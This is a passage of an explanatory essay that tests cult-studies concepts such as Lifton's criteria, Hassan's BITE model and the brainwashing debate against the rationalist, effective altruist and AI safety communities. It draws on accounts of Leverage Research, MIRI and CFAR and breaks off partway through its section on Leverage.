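# Is It a Cult? Cult-Studies Concepts Applied to the Rationalist, Effective Altruist and AI Safety Communities

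## What scholars mean by a cult, and how well their checklists work

The rationalist, effective altruist and AI safety communities are overlapping movements centred in the San Francisco Bay Area. The rationalist community grew up in the late 2000s around the forum LessWrong and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence. The essays, known as the Sequences, are mainly about how to reason well and notice one's own biases. Effective altruism (EA), which took its name in 2011, tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, from malaria nets to the prevention of engineered pandemics. The AI safety community is made up of researchers, organisations and funders working to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, many of whom came out of the other two movements. The three communities share funders, conferences, friendships and often houses, but the overlap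 is far from complete. Someone who gives a tenth of their salary to malaria charities may never have opened LessWrong, and some engineers who work on AI safety have no tie to either of the other two movements.

Journalists, critics, former members and some insiders have compared these communities to cults. Some mean the communities as a whole. Others mean small groups that formed inside or beside them, such as Leverage Research and the Zizians, and argue that a mostly healthy community keeps producing such groups. Still others think the label explains little. All of them draw on a few concepts, from psychiatry and the sociology of religion, that scholars have disputed for half a century.

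Scholars disagree even on what to call these groups. According to a clinical overview in Psychiatric Times, most sociologists of religion write "new religious movement", while many clinicians keep "cult", perhaps because they see more of the people who were harmed. Kent and Lindquist (2019) observe in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* that the choice usually reveals how a scholar feels about the group. Some writers prefer "high-demand group", meaning one that asks for an unusual share of its members' time, money, loyalty or obedience. There is good reason to want a more neutral term. In January 1979, two months after more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana, a pollster asked residents of Washington, DC about a list of religious movements that included one that did not exist. One in ten claimed to have heard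 of it and over a quarter disliked it, the British sociologist Eileen Barker (1986) recounts in *Religious Movements*.

### The concepts

The oldest of the checklists comes from the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) he reported on people whom the Chinese Communists had put through a programme of indoctrination, some in prisons and some in special colleges. "Thought reform" is his name for systematic pressure to change a person's beliefs and identity, and he described the environment that exerts it by eight criteria:

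- Milieu control: the group controls what members hear and say, and in the end what they say to themselves.
- Mystical manipulation: leaders stage experiences that seem to members to arise spontaneously.
- Demand for purity: the group splits the world, and each member, into good and evil, and never stops purifying.
- Cult of confession: members accuse themselves and one another, and the shame keeps them in line.
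- Sacred science: the doctrine is morally beyond question and also claims scientific precision.
- Loading the language: slogans and clichés replace thought about complicated matters.
- Doctrine over person: when experience contradicts the doctrine, members must disown the experience.
- Dispensing of existence: the group decides who has a right to exist, usually in a metaphorical sense and occasionally in a literal one.

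Lifton saw related practices in the American politics of the McCarthy years and in some training and educational programmes, so partial matches are not rare. Thirty years later he set out a narrower test in "Cult Formation", an essay in the *Harvard Mental Health Letter* of February 1991. (A copy that circulates online is wrongly dated 1981.) By this test, a cult has a charismatic leader who becomes an object of worship as the group's original principles lose their force, it practises thought reform, and the leader and an inner circle exploit the members economically, sexually or otherwise. Many groups that would meet some of the eight criteria are not cults by this test. For example, a circle of friends can have jargon, demands for purity and public self-criticism without a leader they worship.

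Steven Hassan, an American mental health counsellor, was 19 when he joined the Unification Church of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. He left in 1976 after his family persuaded him to listen to former members, who introduced him to Lifton's criteria. His BITE model, which dates from 1988, sorts the methods that controlling groups use into four categories. Behaviour control covers where members live, how they sleep and eat, their sex lives and their money. Information control covers deception, spying and limits on outside sources. Thought control includes black-and-white doctrine, loaded language and techniques for silencing doubt, and emotion control includes guilt, fear and the conviction that leaving will bring disaster. Hassan took behaviour, thought and emotion from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict,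 and added information himself.

According to Freedom of Mind's *BITE model* (2023), a short guide from Hassan's own organisation, no group has to use every method on the list, but a few, such as deception and teaching members to distrust critics, are universal. The guide treats a group as more controlling the more items it matches, but it doesn't weight the items. Under behaviour, discouraging individualism and permitting torture and murder each take up one line, so a count of matches can mislead badly.

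The German sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, wanted to know why people obey. They may obey because law or custom gives an office the right to command. Under charismatic authority, they obey a person they believe has extraordinary gifts. Weber used the term neutrally, for prophets and war heroes alike. Such authority is unstable because it lasts only while followers recognise it, so the leader has to keep proving the gift. If the group is to outlive its founder, or merely to pay its staff, somebody must settle who comes next, who holds which post and where the money comes from. Personal devotion then gives way to tradition, or to an organisation with offices and salaries, in a process Weber called the routinisation of charisma. For a movement that formed around one man's essays, it is therefore worth finding out how much people still defer to him and how much boards, employers and grant-makers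 have taken over.

In 1972 the British sociologist Colin Campbell described the cultic milieu, a loose subculture of people who seek out rejected knowledge such as unorthodox science, alternative medicine and esoteric religion. In Campbell's account, individual cults form and dissolve quickly, but the milieu persists and new cults keep emerging from it. People in the milieu read the same magazines, go to the same talks and drift from group to group. They tolerate one another's ideas because people with orthodox views look down on all of them. The concept leads us to expect turnover, but it doesn't imply that the milieu as a whole controls anyone.

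### Hassan's survey

Of these four men, only Hassan tried to turn his ideas into a scoring instrument and validate it. For his doctoral dissertation, *The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* (Hassan 2021, completed in 2020), he converted the checklist into 132 statements about life in a group, which respondents rated from 1 (never) to 6 (always). He shared the link with friends and family, on his own websites and social media accounts, and in Reddit forums for former Mormons, Jehovah's Witnesses, Scientologists and members of multi-level marketing companies. In less than two weeks, 1,044 people took part. About 83% called themselves former members of a high-control group and about 4% current members. About 71% had grown up in the group they described.

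Hassan then ran a principal component analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying dimensions in a large set of answers. A single dimension accounted for 35% of the variation. Hassan named it "authoritarian control" and treated the rest as noise. So people who report one kind of control tend to report the others too. But the four parts of BITE did not emerge as four dimensions, and the analysis therefore gives little support to dividing control that way.

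He also reported high internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.98 out of a maximum of 1 for the full set of questions (the dissertation also gives 0.93). The high figure partly reflects the number of questions, because alpha rises as questions are added. For *k* questions with an average correlation of *r*, standardised alpha is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With 132 questions, an average correlation of only 0.29 is enough for an alpha of 0.98.

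None of these figures indicates whether the questionnaire distinguishes controlling groups from harmless ones. Testing that would require scores from both kinds of group. Hassan included some groups he considered harmless on the list, such as the Boy Scouts, but his results don't compare their scores with those of the other groups.

The Italian sociologist Massimo Introvigne makes this objection forcefully. He argues that the respondents were self-selected former members who already believed that a cult had harmed them, so they were bound to agree with a list of cult harms. Introvigne is not neutral, since he is a long-standing opponent of the anti-cult movement and the founder and director of CESNUR, a network of scholars who study new religions. He also overstates his case slightly, since about one in nine respondents said they were not former members. But Hassan's own description of how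 he recruited respondents confirms the substance of the complaint.

Introvigne's broader objection is that the BITE indicators are loose enough to fit political parties and universities. Brian Birmingham, a self-described former member of an abusive authoritarian group who worked for Hassan for almost three years, makes a similar criticism. He found the model helpful in his own recovery but thinks a person with an agenda could use it to indict nearly anyone, including Jesus.

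Hassan had conceded part of this in his dissertation, where he warned that a convenience sample limits how far the results generalise, and that the survey may have attracted people who already knew his books. In Psychiatric Times' *Putting the New Framework into Practice* (2022), he and two co-authors wrote that better samples are hard to get because controlling groups keep members away from researchers or coach their answers, and because many people who leave such groups do not realise they were in one.

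Current members are hard to reach, but that does not explain the missing comparison, since soldiers, junior doctors and start-up employees are easy enough to survey. The claim that some people do not realise what they left is also a problem for a scientific instrument, because if a former member's denial can itself be a product of indoctrination, it is hard to see what answer would count against the model. Hassan lists falsifiability among his open questions.

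Researchers have long had to decide how much weight to give former members' testimony. Barker noted in her review that studies of people who had left new religions repeatedly found that those who had gone through "deprogramming", often after a kidnapping, condemned the group more harshly than those who had left on their own. CREST (2026), a British centre for research on security threats, similarly says that people who leave on bad terms tend to view their whole earlier experience more negatively. Fewer than 2% of Hassan's sample had left through a counselling intervention, so deprogramming cannot explain the answers. Ex-member forums may have had a milder influence by giving people a shared vocabulary for what had happened to them. The same caution applies to the Group Psychological Abuse Scale, a rival instrument that Psychiatric Times says came from a study of 308 former members of 101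 groups.

All this is a reason to separate the events former members report from their interpretations of them. A witness can know whether a leader took someone's savings, and a bank statement can confirm it, but whether that amounted to mind control is a matter of interpretation.

### The brainwashing dispute

The checklists rest on the claim that some groups can take over a person's mind. Anthony and Robbins (2004) remark in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements* that a disproportionate share of the research on new religions has focused on this claim. In the 1970s, anxious parents heard that cults had techniques almost nobody could resist or recover from, and some paid deprogrammers to abduct their adult children.

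Barker tested the idea on the Unification Church. She followed more than a thousand people who agreed to attend its residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator (1984), in a review of Barker's book, reported that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. Barker's own later figures are a little lower, at 8% and under 4%. Barker (2011) concludes in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that the techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible". A psychologist who followed 104 potential recruits in the United States at about the same time got similar results.

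Those later figures appear in *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, a LessWrong post that grew out of work for the Singularity Institute, the research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. So the rationalists have read this literature, and they have a stake in it. The post concludes that brainwashing as the public imagines it does not exist or has almost no effect. Barker's numbers on recruitment support that conclusion. Lifton's own cases do too, since thought reform produced far more compliance than conversion, even in prison. By Introvigne's account, all forty people Lifton studied signed pro-Communist statements, but only two kept a favourable view after their release.

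These figures do not refute a narrower theory. Zablocki (2005), an American sociologist who defends the word "brainwashing", applies it only to people who have already converted. He argues that the process binds them to the group's world view so tightly that they come to feel they would lose too much by leaving. He focuses on these losses, which may include friends, family, work and a sense of who one is. He does not claim that brainwashing destroys free will, an idea he considers untestable and blames on clinicians.

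Barker's study counts only partly against this version. If most people who join leave within two years, the group's hold on the average recruit cannot be very strong. But Zablocki is writing about the committed few who stay, and we can learn little about them from an average over everyone who joined. He also separates whether such a process can happen from how often it does. A few well-documented cases would show that it can happen, but they would not support any conclusion about cults in general.

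The two camps never settled their dispute over brainwashing. Zablocki counted 98 propositions in a critique by the psychologist Dick Anthony and rejected every one. Kent and Lindquist attribute the stalemate partly to vagueness, since some writers use "brainwashing" for a state of mind and others for a programme that an organisation runs. They also point to financial interests, since scholars have earned fees as expert witnesses and some of the groups have sponsored academic conferences. (Stephen Kent is himself a party to the dispute.) American courts became sceptical of the theory early. In 1990 a federal judge in California excluded expert testimony on coercive persuasion by religious cults because the science was not well enough established.

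The argument has recently moved to trafficking law. Hassan and his co-authors welcome the conviction of Keith Raniere, leader of the group NXIVM, as an opening for further cases. Religion Watch reports in *Brainwashing's second act still targeting religion* (2026) that Introvigne and a colleague see the old brainwashing theory returning through legislation. Federal trafficking law at least depends on force, fraud or coercion, which a prosecutor can try to prove act by act, but a high checklist score is not that kind of evidence.

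### Clearer Thinking's fifteen criteria

A more recent checklist comes from Clearer Thinking, a website that offers free tools for reasoning and decision-making. Its founder, Spencer Greenberg, moves in the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Users choose a group and rate it from 0 to 4 on 15 criteria, including whether it withholds information from newcomers, expects large gifts of money, discourages close ties with outsiders and shares uncommon predictions about the future. The ratings produce a score out of 100, and Jones's Peoples Temple scores close to the maximum. Finally, users rate how far they personally consider the group a cult, from 0% to 100%.

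In 2025, about nine months after the launch, the site published an analysis of data from 1,528 users. In *What makes something a cult?*, Travis M. reports how well each criterion predicts the final answer, termed "perceived cultishness". The analysis uses only ratings from people who belonged to the group they were rating or had left it. Discouraging outside information was the strongest single predictor. Unusual predictions were the weakest, with a correlation of 0.36, so this item alone accounts for about 13% of the variation. Unusual practices were only slightly stronger. All 15 criteria together, adjusted for whether the user was still a member, explained 63%. In that combined model, pressure to conform was the strongest predictor, while unusual predictions and heavy demands on time added nothing statistically significant.

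Strange beliefs, then, are not the main reason people in this sample call a group a cult. That finding favors communities whose best-known belief is that AI may kill everyone, so Greenberg's ties to them are relevant. Nothing suggests that anyone manipulated the data, but the users chose to visit the site, and its readers may be more forgiving of odd forecasts than the general public.

Travis M. treats the 63% as some validation of the tool, but it shows only that the questions capture what these users mean by "cult". A checklist could do that perfectly without detecting harm. If everybody wrongly believed chanting to be dangerous, for example, users would rate chanting groups as cultish, and a checklist that included chanting would predict their ratings very well. The same person also supplies both the checklist answers and the overall verdict in one sitting, and gives the verdict only after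 working through 15 questions about cult-like traits, which may influence it. Conversely, as Travis M. acknowledges, someone who has already decided that a group is a cult may remember it as more secretive than it was.

To test whether a checklist detects harm, researchers would need a measure of harm that does not depend on the rater's opinion, such as criminal convictions, emptied bank accounts or hospital admissions. Raters who did not know these outcomes would score harmful groups alongside equally intense groups that had hurt no one, perhaps a monastery or an Olympic rowing squad. The checklist would pass if its scores distinguished the two kinds of group. Neither Hassan's dissertation nor the Clearer Thinking analysis includes such a test.

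## The case that the communities are themselves cult-like

Critics who direct the charge at whole communities, and not just at splinter groups, give different reasons. In summer 2024 an essayist in The New Atlantis, an American magazine about technology and society, looked at effective altruism's pledges, group houses, castles and unhappy former members and found it hard not to think "cult". Max Read, who writes a newsletter about technology, argued in early 2025 that the rationalist programme as a whole produces people who are ready to join a cult. That August, in The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025), Cade Metz described the rationalists' Berkeley headquarters as a temple and quoted Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain, who thought the movement would not have to get much stranger to count as a cult.

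The essayist makes the most ambitious argument, blaming effective altruism's founding idea as well as its excesses. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that a child dying far away has the same claim on us as a child drowning in a pond in front of us. If distance makes no difference, the essayist reasons, then the theory includes no point at which anyone has done enough. Effective altruists can stay moderate only by taking limits from other moral traditions, and the movement's own writers treat those limits as biases.

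Read adds a psychological argument, starting from LessWrong's description of the people who will like it there as curious, keen to improve, willing to change their minds and unafraid of weird conclusions. He thinks each of these qualities is good on its own, but that together they describe someone who feels inadequate, wants friends and can't dismiss a bad argument by saying it sounds nuts.

Together, these arguments make the serious charge that a community could end up controlling its members even if nobody meant harm or gave orders. This might happen if it took in people who distrust their own instincts, gave them a duty with no upper limit and surrounded them with friends who feel the same.

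Neither writer shows that this is what usually happens. Read infers the character of rationalists from a welcome page, and the same description would also fit a good doctoral student. If leaders believed in the unlimited duty, one would expect them to pressure people who hold back. But the essayist also reports that Julia Wise, a former president of Giving What We Can, which runs a pledge to donate 10% of one's income, tells people to take the parts of the philosophy that work for them.

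### The text, the author and the jargon

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Sequences are the obvious candidate for the communities' scripture. People meet every Tuesday evening to discuss them at Lighthaven, a complex in Berkeley, and Metz describes the meetings as almost like a Bible study. A locked door there bears the sign "Eliezer Yudkowsky's Office". Critics see the Sequences as an example of what Lifton called sacred science, and Yudkowsky's standing as an example of what Weber called charismatic authority.

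A group must do more than read and discuss the same texts to fit either concept. A sacred science makes doubt morally off limits, but effective altruists attack Yudkowsky's reasoning on the movement's own forum. One of them called his views on animal consciousness "utterly nutty" and complained that too many people defer to him, including some who are nearly certain that AI will kill them before they turn 40. So people do defer to him, but they can also disagree with him loudly and remain members. Yudkowsky also gives few orders. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist who interviewed community members for Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, writes that Yudkowsky has stayed out of community-building since the first group house.

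Critics say the communities' private vocabulary meets Lifton's criterion of loaded language. The essayist in The New Atlantis, a former programmer, describes people who respond to any remark by naming the cognitive bias behind it, and found a LessWrong post that lists 140 biases. Many of these terms come from published psychology, and outsiders use them too. Still, "that's survivorship bias" can stop thought if the speaker never explains which cases are missing. The habit is irritating and sometimes evasive, but it would be evidence of control only if people suffered for refusing to talk that way.

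### Doom, guilt and money

Epstein objects mainly to the communities' focus on the future. He told Metz that cultish and fundamentalist religions get people to ignore their common sense about present problems and attend to a fantastical time to come. A recent rationalist winter solstice celebration lends his objection some support. Brennan, the master of ceremonies, spoke of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and told the audience that if humanity fails, all the children will die and so will everyone else.

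On Hassan's checklist, this would fall under emotion control. But doctors and climate scientists frighten people too, and the checklist is about fear that keeps members obedient. Some people also came to the belief independently of the community. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the methods behind today's AI, has said his independent impression is that the existential danger is above 50%. Metz himself broke the news in 2023 that Hinton had left Google to speak about the risks. Many of Hinton's former students disagree with him, as happens in most scientific disputes.

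The critics have a better case on guilt, which corresponds to Lifton's demand for purity and which former insiders have described. Tyler Alterman, once director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told Tara Isabella Burton for her New Atlantis article *Rational Magic* (2023) that he had seen his unhappiness as a necessary sacrifice. He had screened potential friends for their usefulness as allies against existential risk, and he changed his priorities only after depression and a stomach illness left him unable to work. In 2025 a rationalist went through a list of ten warning signs on LessWrong to show that the community was not a cult. The writer conceded only one, saying that many members, the writer included, feel that they are never good enough.

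These people suffered, and the ideas probably contributed. But their accounts include no one who demands the sacrifice and punishes those who stop. Alterman now belongs to the "postrationalists", a loose group of former rationalists and effective altruists interested in meditation, tarot and religion. According to Burton, the postrationalists have kept and even strengthened their links with the old community.

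Critics treat large donations as evidence of economic exploitation, the last part of Lifton's 1991 test. Wise and her husband, for example, pledged half their income and claim to have spent only $15,000 of $245,000 in one year, though she asks far less of others. But the money goes outside the group. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, says it has directed more than $1 billion to causes such as malaria nets and vitamin supplements, and estimates that this has saved 215,000 lives.

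The essayist answers by citing two property purchases. One effective altruist organisation bought a castle in the Czech Republic, and the Centre for Effective Altruism paid £15 million for a fifteenth-century manor house outside Oxford, a sum the essayist calculates could have saved 3,458 people from malaria. Donors may reasonably resent that, but buying a manor for conferences is very different from a guru living on his followers' wages.

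Critics also cite Sam Bankman-Fried, a major funder of both movements, whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023. He stole $8 billion from the customers of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Most of those customers had nothing to do with effective altruism, so the case is better evidence of how the movement judges its funders than of how it treats its members.

### Homes, partners and jobs

Some people in Berkeley find their housemates, partners and employers in the same circle. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher at McGill University and Meta, told Metz that gatherings like MATS, a training programme held at Lighthaven each summer, matter more than academia for getting into AI safety. Critics call this milieu control. That is too strong a description of the whole community, because nobody forbids outside friends or newspapers, and Lighthaven is a conference venue where few people live for long. But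 closeness gives some people power over others. Zablocki's point about how much a person would lose by leaving applies to anyone whose landlord, partner and boss all know one another.

The most damaging evidence concerns sexual misconduct. Read quotes a Bloomberg investigation by Ellen Huet in which five women alleged sexual assault or misconduct by men in the community. Women who had gone to the police or to community mediators said others branded them as trouble and protected the men. In 2018 two people accused a volunteer of abusing them during relationships. He volunteered at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs rationality workshops in the Bay Area. CFAR circulated a summary of its own inquiry into earlier claims, which largely cleared him and described him as an ally. After an outcry it apologised for a "terribly inadequate" response, disbanded the committee responsible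 and banned him from its events.

The men have been accused but not convicted. CFAR's apology, however, is an admission about its own conduct, and it shows that CFAR considered a man's usefulness to the mission when it should have been considering the complaint. Universities and churches have failed in the same way, so this alone does not make a community a cult, but a looser community would have found the harm easier to avoid.

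### How insiders have answered

Yudkowsky took up the question in December 2007, before LessWrong existed. *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* begins with a report by Cade Metz in The Register that some of Wikipedia's top administrators had become obsessed with banning critics. Yudkowsky thought that, if the story was true, ordinary human nature explained it, because people divide the world into insiders and outsiders and overrate whatever serves their cause. He argued that any group with an unusual goal will therefore slide towards cultishness unless its members keep resisting, just as a house warms up once the air conditioning goes off. A noble cause doesn't prevent this, and neither does calling the cause "rationality", as he thought the circle around the novelist Ayn Rand had shown.

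The same month, in *Cultish Countercultishness*, Yudkowsky argued that people should look at each of a group's traits separately instead of asking "is it a cult?" We can infer a great deal about an animal from knowing that it is a dog, but the traits of cults do not come in a bundle like that. We can't deduce whether a group starves its members from the fact that it adores its big idea. In arguments about a particular group, one side finds a trait on a checklist that fits, the other finds one that doesn't, and both consider the matter closed. Yudkowsky told readers to stay away from any group that deprives people of sleep or threatens dissenters with beatings, whatever it is called. He suspected that people who ask the question nervously are mostly afraid of looking odd, and pointed out that real cults use the same fear to keep members in. He also named talk of an all-powerful AI and advice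 about how to think as two risk factors in his own work.

Much of this holds up well, and it anticipates the problem with counting matches on the BITE model. But the air conditioner is only an analogy, and one reader asked whether there really are more cultish ways to run a group than sane ones, as the talk of entropy implies. The remedy also relies on individuals. Yudkowsky tells readers to inspect the group's reasoning and take responsibility for their own, but a person can reason well and still be unable to risk a quarrel with an employer. A leader can't easily judge his own influence either. In *You’re Calling Who A Cult Leader?* (2009), Yudkowsky admitted that he could not tell whether long-time readers agreed with him because he made sense or because he had "developed creepy mind-control powers".

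Others on LessWrong preferred the checklists. One member restated Lifton's eight criteria for the forum and advised readers to watch a group as an alien zoologist would, ignoring members' explanations and noting whether they avoid people who have left. Several readers called this a rehash of anti-cult clichés from the 1980s, with no data behind it. One objected that the list did not help in thinking about Leverage Research, a Bay Area think tank with many rationalists and effective altruists on its staff. Another replied that if the criteria made Leverage a cult, the criteria were probably right. Some years later, former staff went public about Leverage, and their accounts supported the checklist's result.

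The 2025 defence, written in reply to Metz, is weaker than its score of one out of ten suggests. Its best points are that no central body can demand allegiance, that people who leave keep their friends, and that effective altruists have run a contest with cash prizes for the best criticism of their movement. But one of the ten signs is that books or articles document a group's abuses. The writer took this to mean that the group complains of being abused, and answered no. On the correct reading, the Bloomberg investigation alone would count. The writer also denied that the community ostracises victims who speak up, but some of the women told Huet that it does.

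Commenters also objected that Mormons do not feel they are in a cult either, and that a group with something to hide would carefully defend itself on technical criteria too. Another member replied that this leaves an innocent group with nothing it can say in its defence. Someone proposed keeping a public record of bad things that have happened in the community and requiring newcomers to read it. Effective altruists have had the same argument. *Is EA a cult?*, a post on their forum, concluded that the movement has some cult characteristics but is not a cult in the extreme sense, and that outsiders who suspect otherwise are "not crazy".

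### Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

The best evidence of control comes from two workplaces and a witness who did not want to call them cults. Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) describes her time as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, from 2015 to 2017. Zoe Curzi, a former Leverage employee, had just published an account of that group. When another commentator wrote that established rationalist communities had norms that prevented such problems, Taylor answered that most of what had gone wrong at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

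Some of what Taylor reports would count as information control. After the leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner, many researchers worked on secret projects, and MIRI told them not to ask one another about their work. People discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, arguing that discussing it could bring the danger closer. Weapons laboratories have similar rules for similar reasons, but Taylor points out that staff who may not discuss the secrecy cannot easily criticise it. She also thinks that a year of hearing that a blog post might help to destroy the world contributed to her later delusion that she could destroy it with her thoughts.

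Debugging, in which one person examines and tries to change another's beliefs, motives or habits, comes closer to Lifton's cult of confession. Taylor says that people mostly debugged those below them in the hierarchy, and that Anna Salamon, then the head of CFAR, did a lot of it. Taylor had also heard that debugging at CFAR became mixed up with disputes that could end with someone leaving. A colleague who joined the discussion remembered having a deep conversation of this kind with Salamon about once every four months. He or she described the debugger as a sort of midwife but acknowledged that the role could carry a lot of power. Therapists normally avoid treating their own employees, but CFAR had no such rule.

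In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. The break involved psychedelics, which she had taken to try to fix several mental problems at once. She says at least three other people in the immediate social circle also needed psychiatric hospitalisation, but that most people there had no such breakdown.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and perhaps the best-known rationalist writer after Yudkowsky, replied that she had left out the main cause. He alleged that most, perhaps all, of the people who had breakdowns had been involved with the Zizians or with a circle around a former head of MIRI, and that this circle encouraged paranoia about MIRI and CFAR, heavy drug use and distrust of psychiatrists. He said he lacked hard evidence for some of this. One man who had been close to the former head and had a breakdown in 2017 answered that his friend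 had nothing to do with it. Another participant pointed out that Alexander was attributing to one man's conversation the kind of mental influence that Leverage had looked crazy for believing in, and Alexander agreed that this was awkward.

One of Taylor's former colleagues, writing from MIRI's side, thought that she was truthfully reporting what she remembered, and worried that a reply from an employer might deter other critics. But some former colleagues thought the comparison with Leverage was misleading, and Salamon reportedly judged Leverage broadly worse on the five points she had gone through. The forum's readers shifted towards Alexander's view. In *Occupational Infohazards*, a follow-up two months later, Taylor recorded that her post had dropped from above 200 points to 61, while his comment stood at 382. Readers may have deferred to him because he was famous, or they may have found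 him convincing.

Taylor argued that the word "cult" makes such harm seem unusual, when ordinary corporations and start-ups also damage people, and she did not regret choosing MIRI over Google. Her account is evidence of unhealthy control at two small organisations in the late 2010s. Because it describes managers debugging their staff, it isn't evidence of similar control over the thousands of people who never worked under such managers and only read LessWrong or give to malaria charities.

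### "Doomer cult" as a political insult

Investors and politicians use the language of cults without any of this detail. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, called the AI risk movement a cult and likened it to older apocalyptic sects. Fortune (2023) reported that he dismissed several of the "doomer" arguments as an irrational moral panic and accused the "thought police" of holding the technology back. His comparison to apocalyptic sects is about the movement's beliefs, and strange predictions counted for little in the Clearer Thinking ratings.

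By 2025 the accusation had more to do with money. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which the headline of *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) presented as a $1 billion plot to brainwash the public. In January 2026 he was warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026). The rationalist and effective altruist movements have indeed put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies, research labs and think tanks, according to Metz. But most lobbies pay for research and advocacy, and reading an alarming report does not make a voter a member of any group.

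Opponents of the tech industry also use the insult. A newsletter summarised Metz's article under the headline *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley*. The compound is a former bed-and-breakfast whose main building dates from 1905. A writer for Tech Policy Press made a more serious argument after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in April 2026. The suspect had told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race, and the writer blamed apocalyptic rhetoric. That argument is about how a frightening forecast may affect a listener, and it could be true even if the listener belonged to no group.

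The philosopher Émile P. Torres criticizes both the doomers and the accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres places both camps in the same futuristic faith, which would make Andreessen a member too.

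## The case that a mostly healthy community produces high-demand groups

The worst harm in these communities has happened in small groups whose members lived and worked together and examined one another's minds. Ozy Brennan, writing for Asterisk in August 2025, thinks the wider community works remarkably well despite these groups. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen rationalist groups with very strange beliefs. Some apparently did no harm, so fewer went badly wrong. Brennan calls the ones that did "dysfunctional" to avoid arguing over what counts as a cult.

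Brennan interviewed ten people from or close to groups including Leverage Research, the Zizians and a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus, and also spoke to people who remembered the community's early years. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. People who rarely trust reporters speak candidly to someone with such ties, but the ties also give a writer reasons to be gentle. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, so readers can't tell where these ties may have softened the writing.

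Ten people can describe what life in these groups was like and how it changed. Their accounts don't show how often rationalist groups go wrong, because Brennan mostly picked groups that already had. That selection also leaves the causes uncertain, because a trait that several failed groups shared may be just as common in groups that did fine.

### How a group goes wrong

Brennan traces the trouble to the Sequences, which imply that someone has worked out an art of better thinking, and that people who learn it will fix their own lives and join the few who shape humanity's future. Some newcomers take this literally and want an authority to remake them and give them a part in shaping that future. Instead they find ordinary people whose techniques, in Brennan's view, amount to introductory statistics and a good therapy workbook. A small group that still promises what they came for can then look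 very attractive.

It appeals most to people in serious difficulty. Many members of the troubled groups were mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to pay Bay Area rents, and a disproportionate number were transgender people, whose families often cut them off. Someone with savings and another place to sleep can object to a bad rule or leave. The barriers to leaving that Zablocki describes build up over time, but many of these people already had nowhere else to go when they joined.

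Distrust of experts removes a check on new authorities. Jessica Taylor told Brennan that rationalists see mainstream ways of establishing the truth as badly flawed, so they try to work things out for themselves, and some of them lack the ability. Others realise that they can't outdo the experts and look for someone who can. Someone who has given up on both conventional authority and their own judgement has no good way to notice that the new authority is wrong.

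Beliefs about AI risk also contribute. Many rationalists expect AI to wipe out humanity unless somebody makes a heroic effort, but few can get a job preventing it. Those who blame this on their own depression or procrastination will do almost anything to fix the problem, so a forecast about AI can lead to endless conversations about psychology. When Brennan asked interviewees what they did all day, one from a group that went wrong recalled tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let down one's comrades. People from Benton House, the first rationalist group house, remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job and scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok.

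Brennan concludes that groups stay healthier when they have a task in the outside world that they can visibly fail at. They also need outsiders, because people judge whether an idea is reasonable by asking whoever is nearby. If the only people around are four housemates who already believe it, it will seem that everyone believes it.

Mike Blume arrived at Benton House depressed, lonely and unemployed, and he believed that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed to learn to program. He had the need, the faith in rationality and the sense of enormous stakes, yet he gained skills and a career, so those three things are not enough to ruin a group. Isolation and inward-looking talk are more likely causes, though they may partly be symptoms, since a group in trouble will talk about itself more and see its friends less.

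### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011. At its peak the project had 45 people, according to a draft history that Leverage Research has published, and its non-profit side spent $3.8 million in eight and a half years. The researchers hoped that understanding people better would help them improve themselves, which would in turn help them understand people better still.

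They began with Connection Theory, which Anders had devised in 2008 to explain how a person's beliefs and goals fit together and to predict what would change them. In charting, people draw these beliefs in boxes connected by arrows. One sample chart shows a mental structure that can underlie harsh self-talk. Belief reporting, which dates from 2014, was a way to find out which beliefs to put in the boxes. A person resolves to tell the truth and then tries to say something like "I'm a capable person". If they feel resistance to saying it, this is taken to mean that they believe the opposite, and they try out possible reasons one by one to find the root of that belief.

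An inner resistance could mean many things, however. Brennan describes how someone might say they didn't love their partner and end the relationship, when they had only been irritated that day. In the worst teams, a debugging session could last six hours, and a trainer who broke a colleague down might be losing sleep to panic attacks caused by her own debugging sessions.

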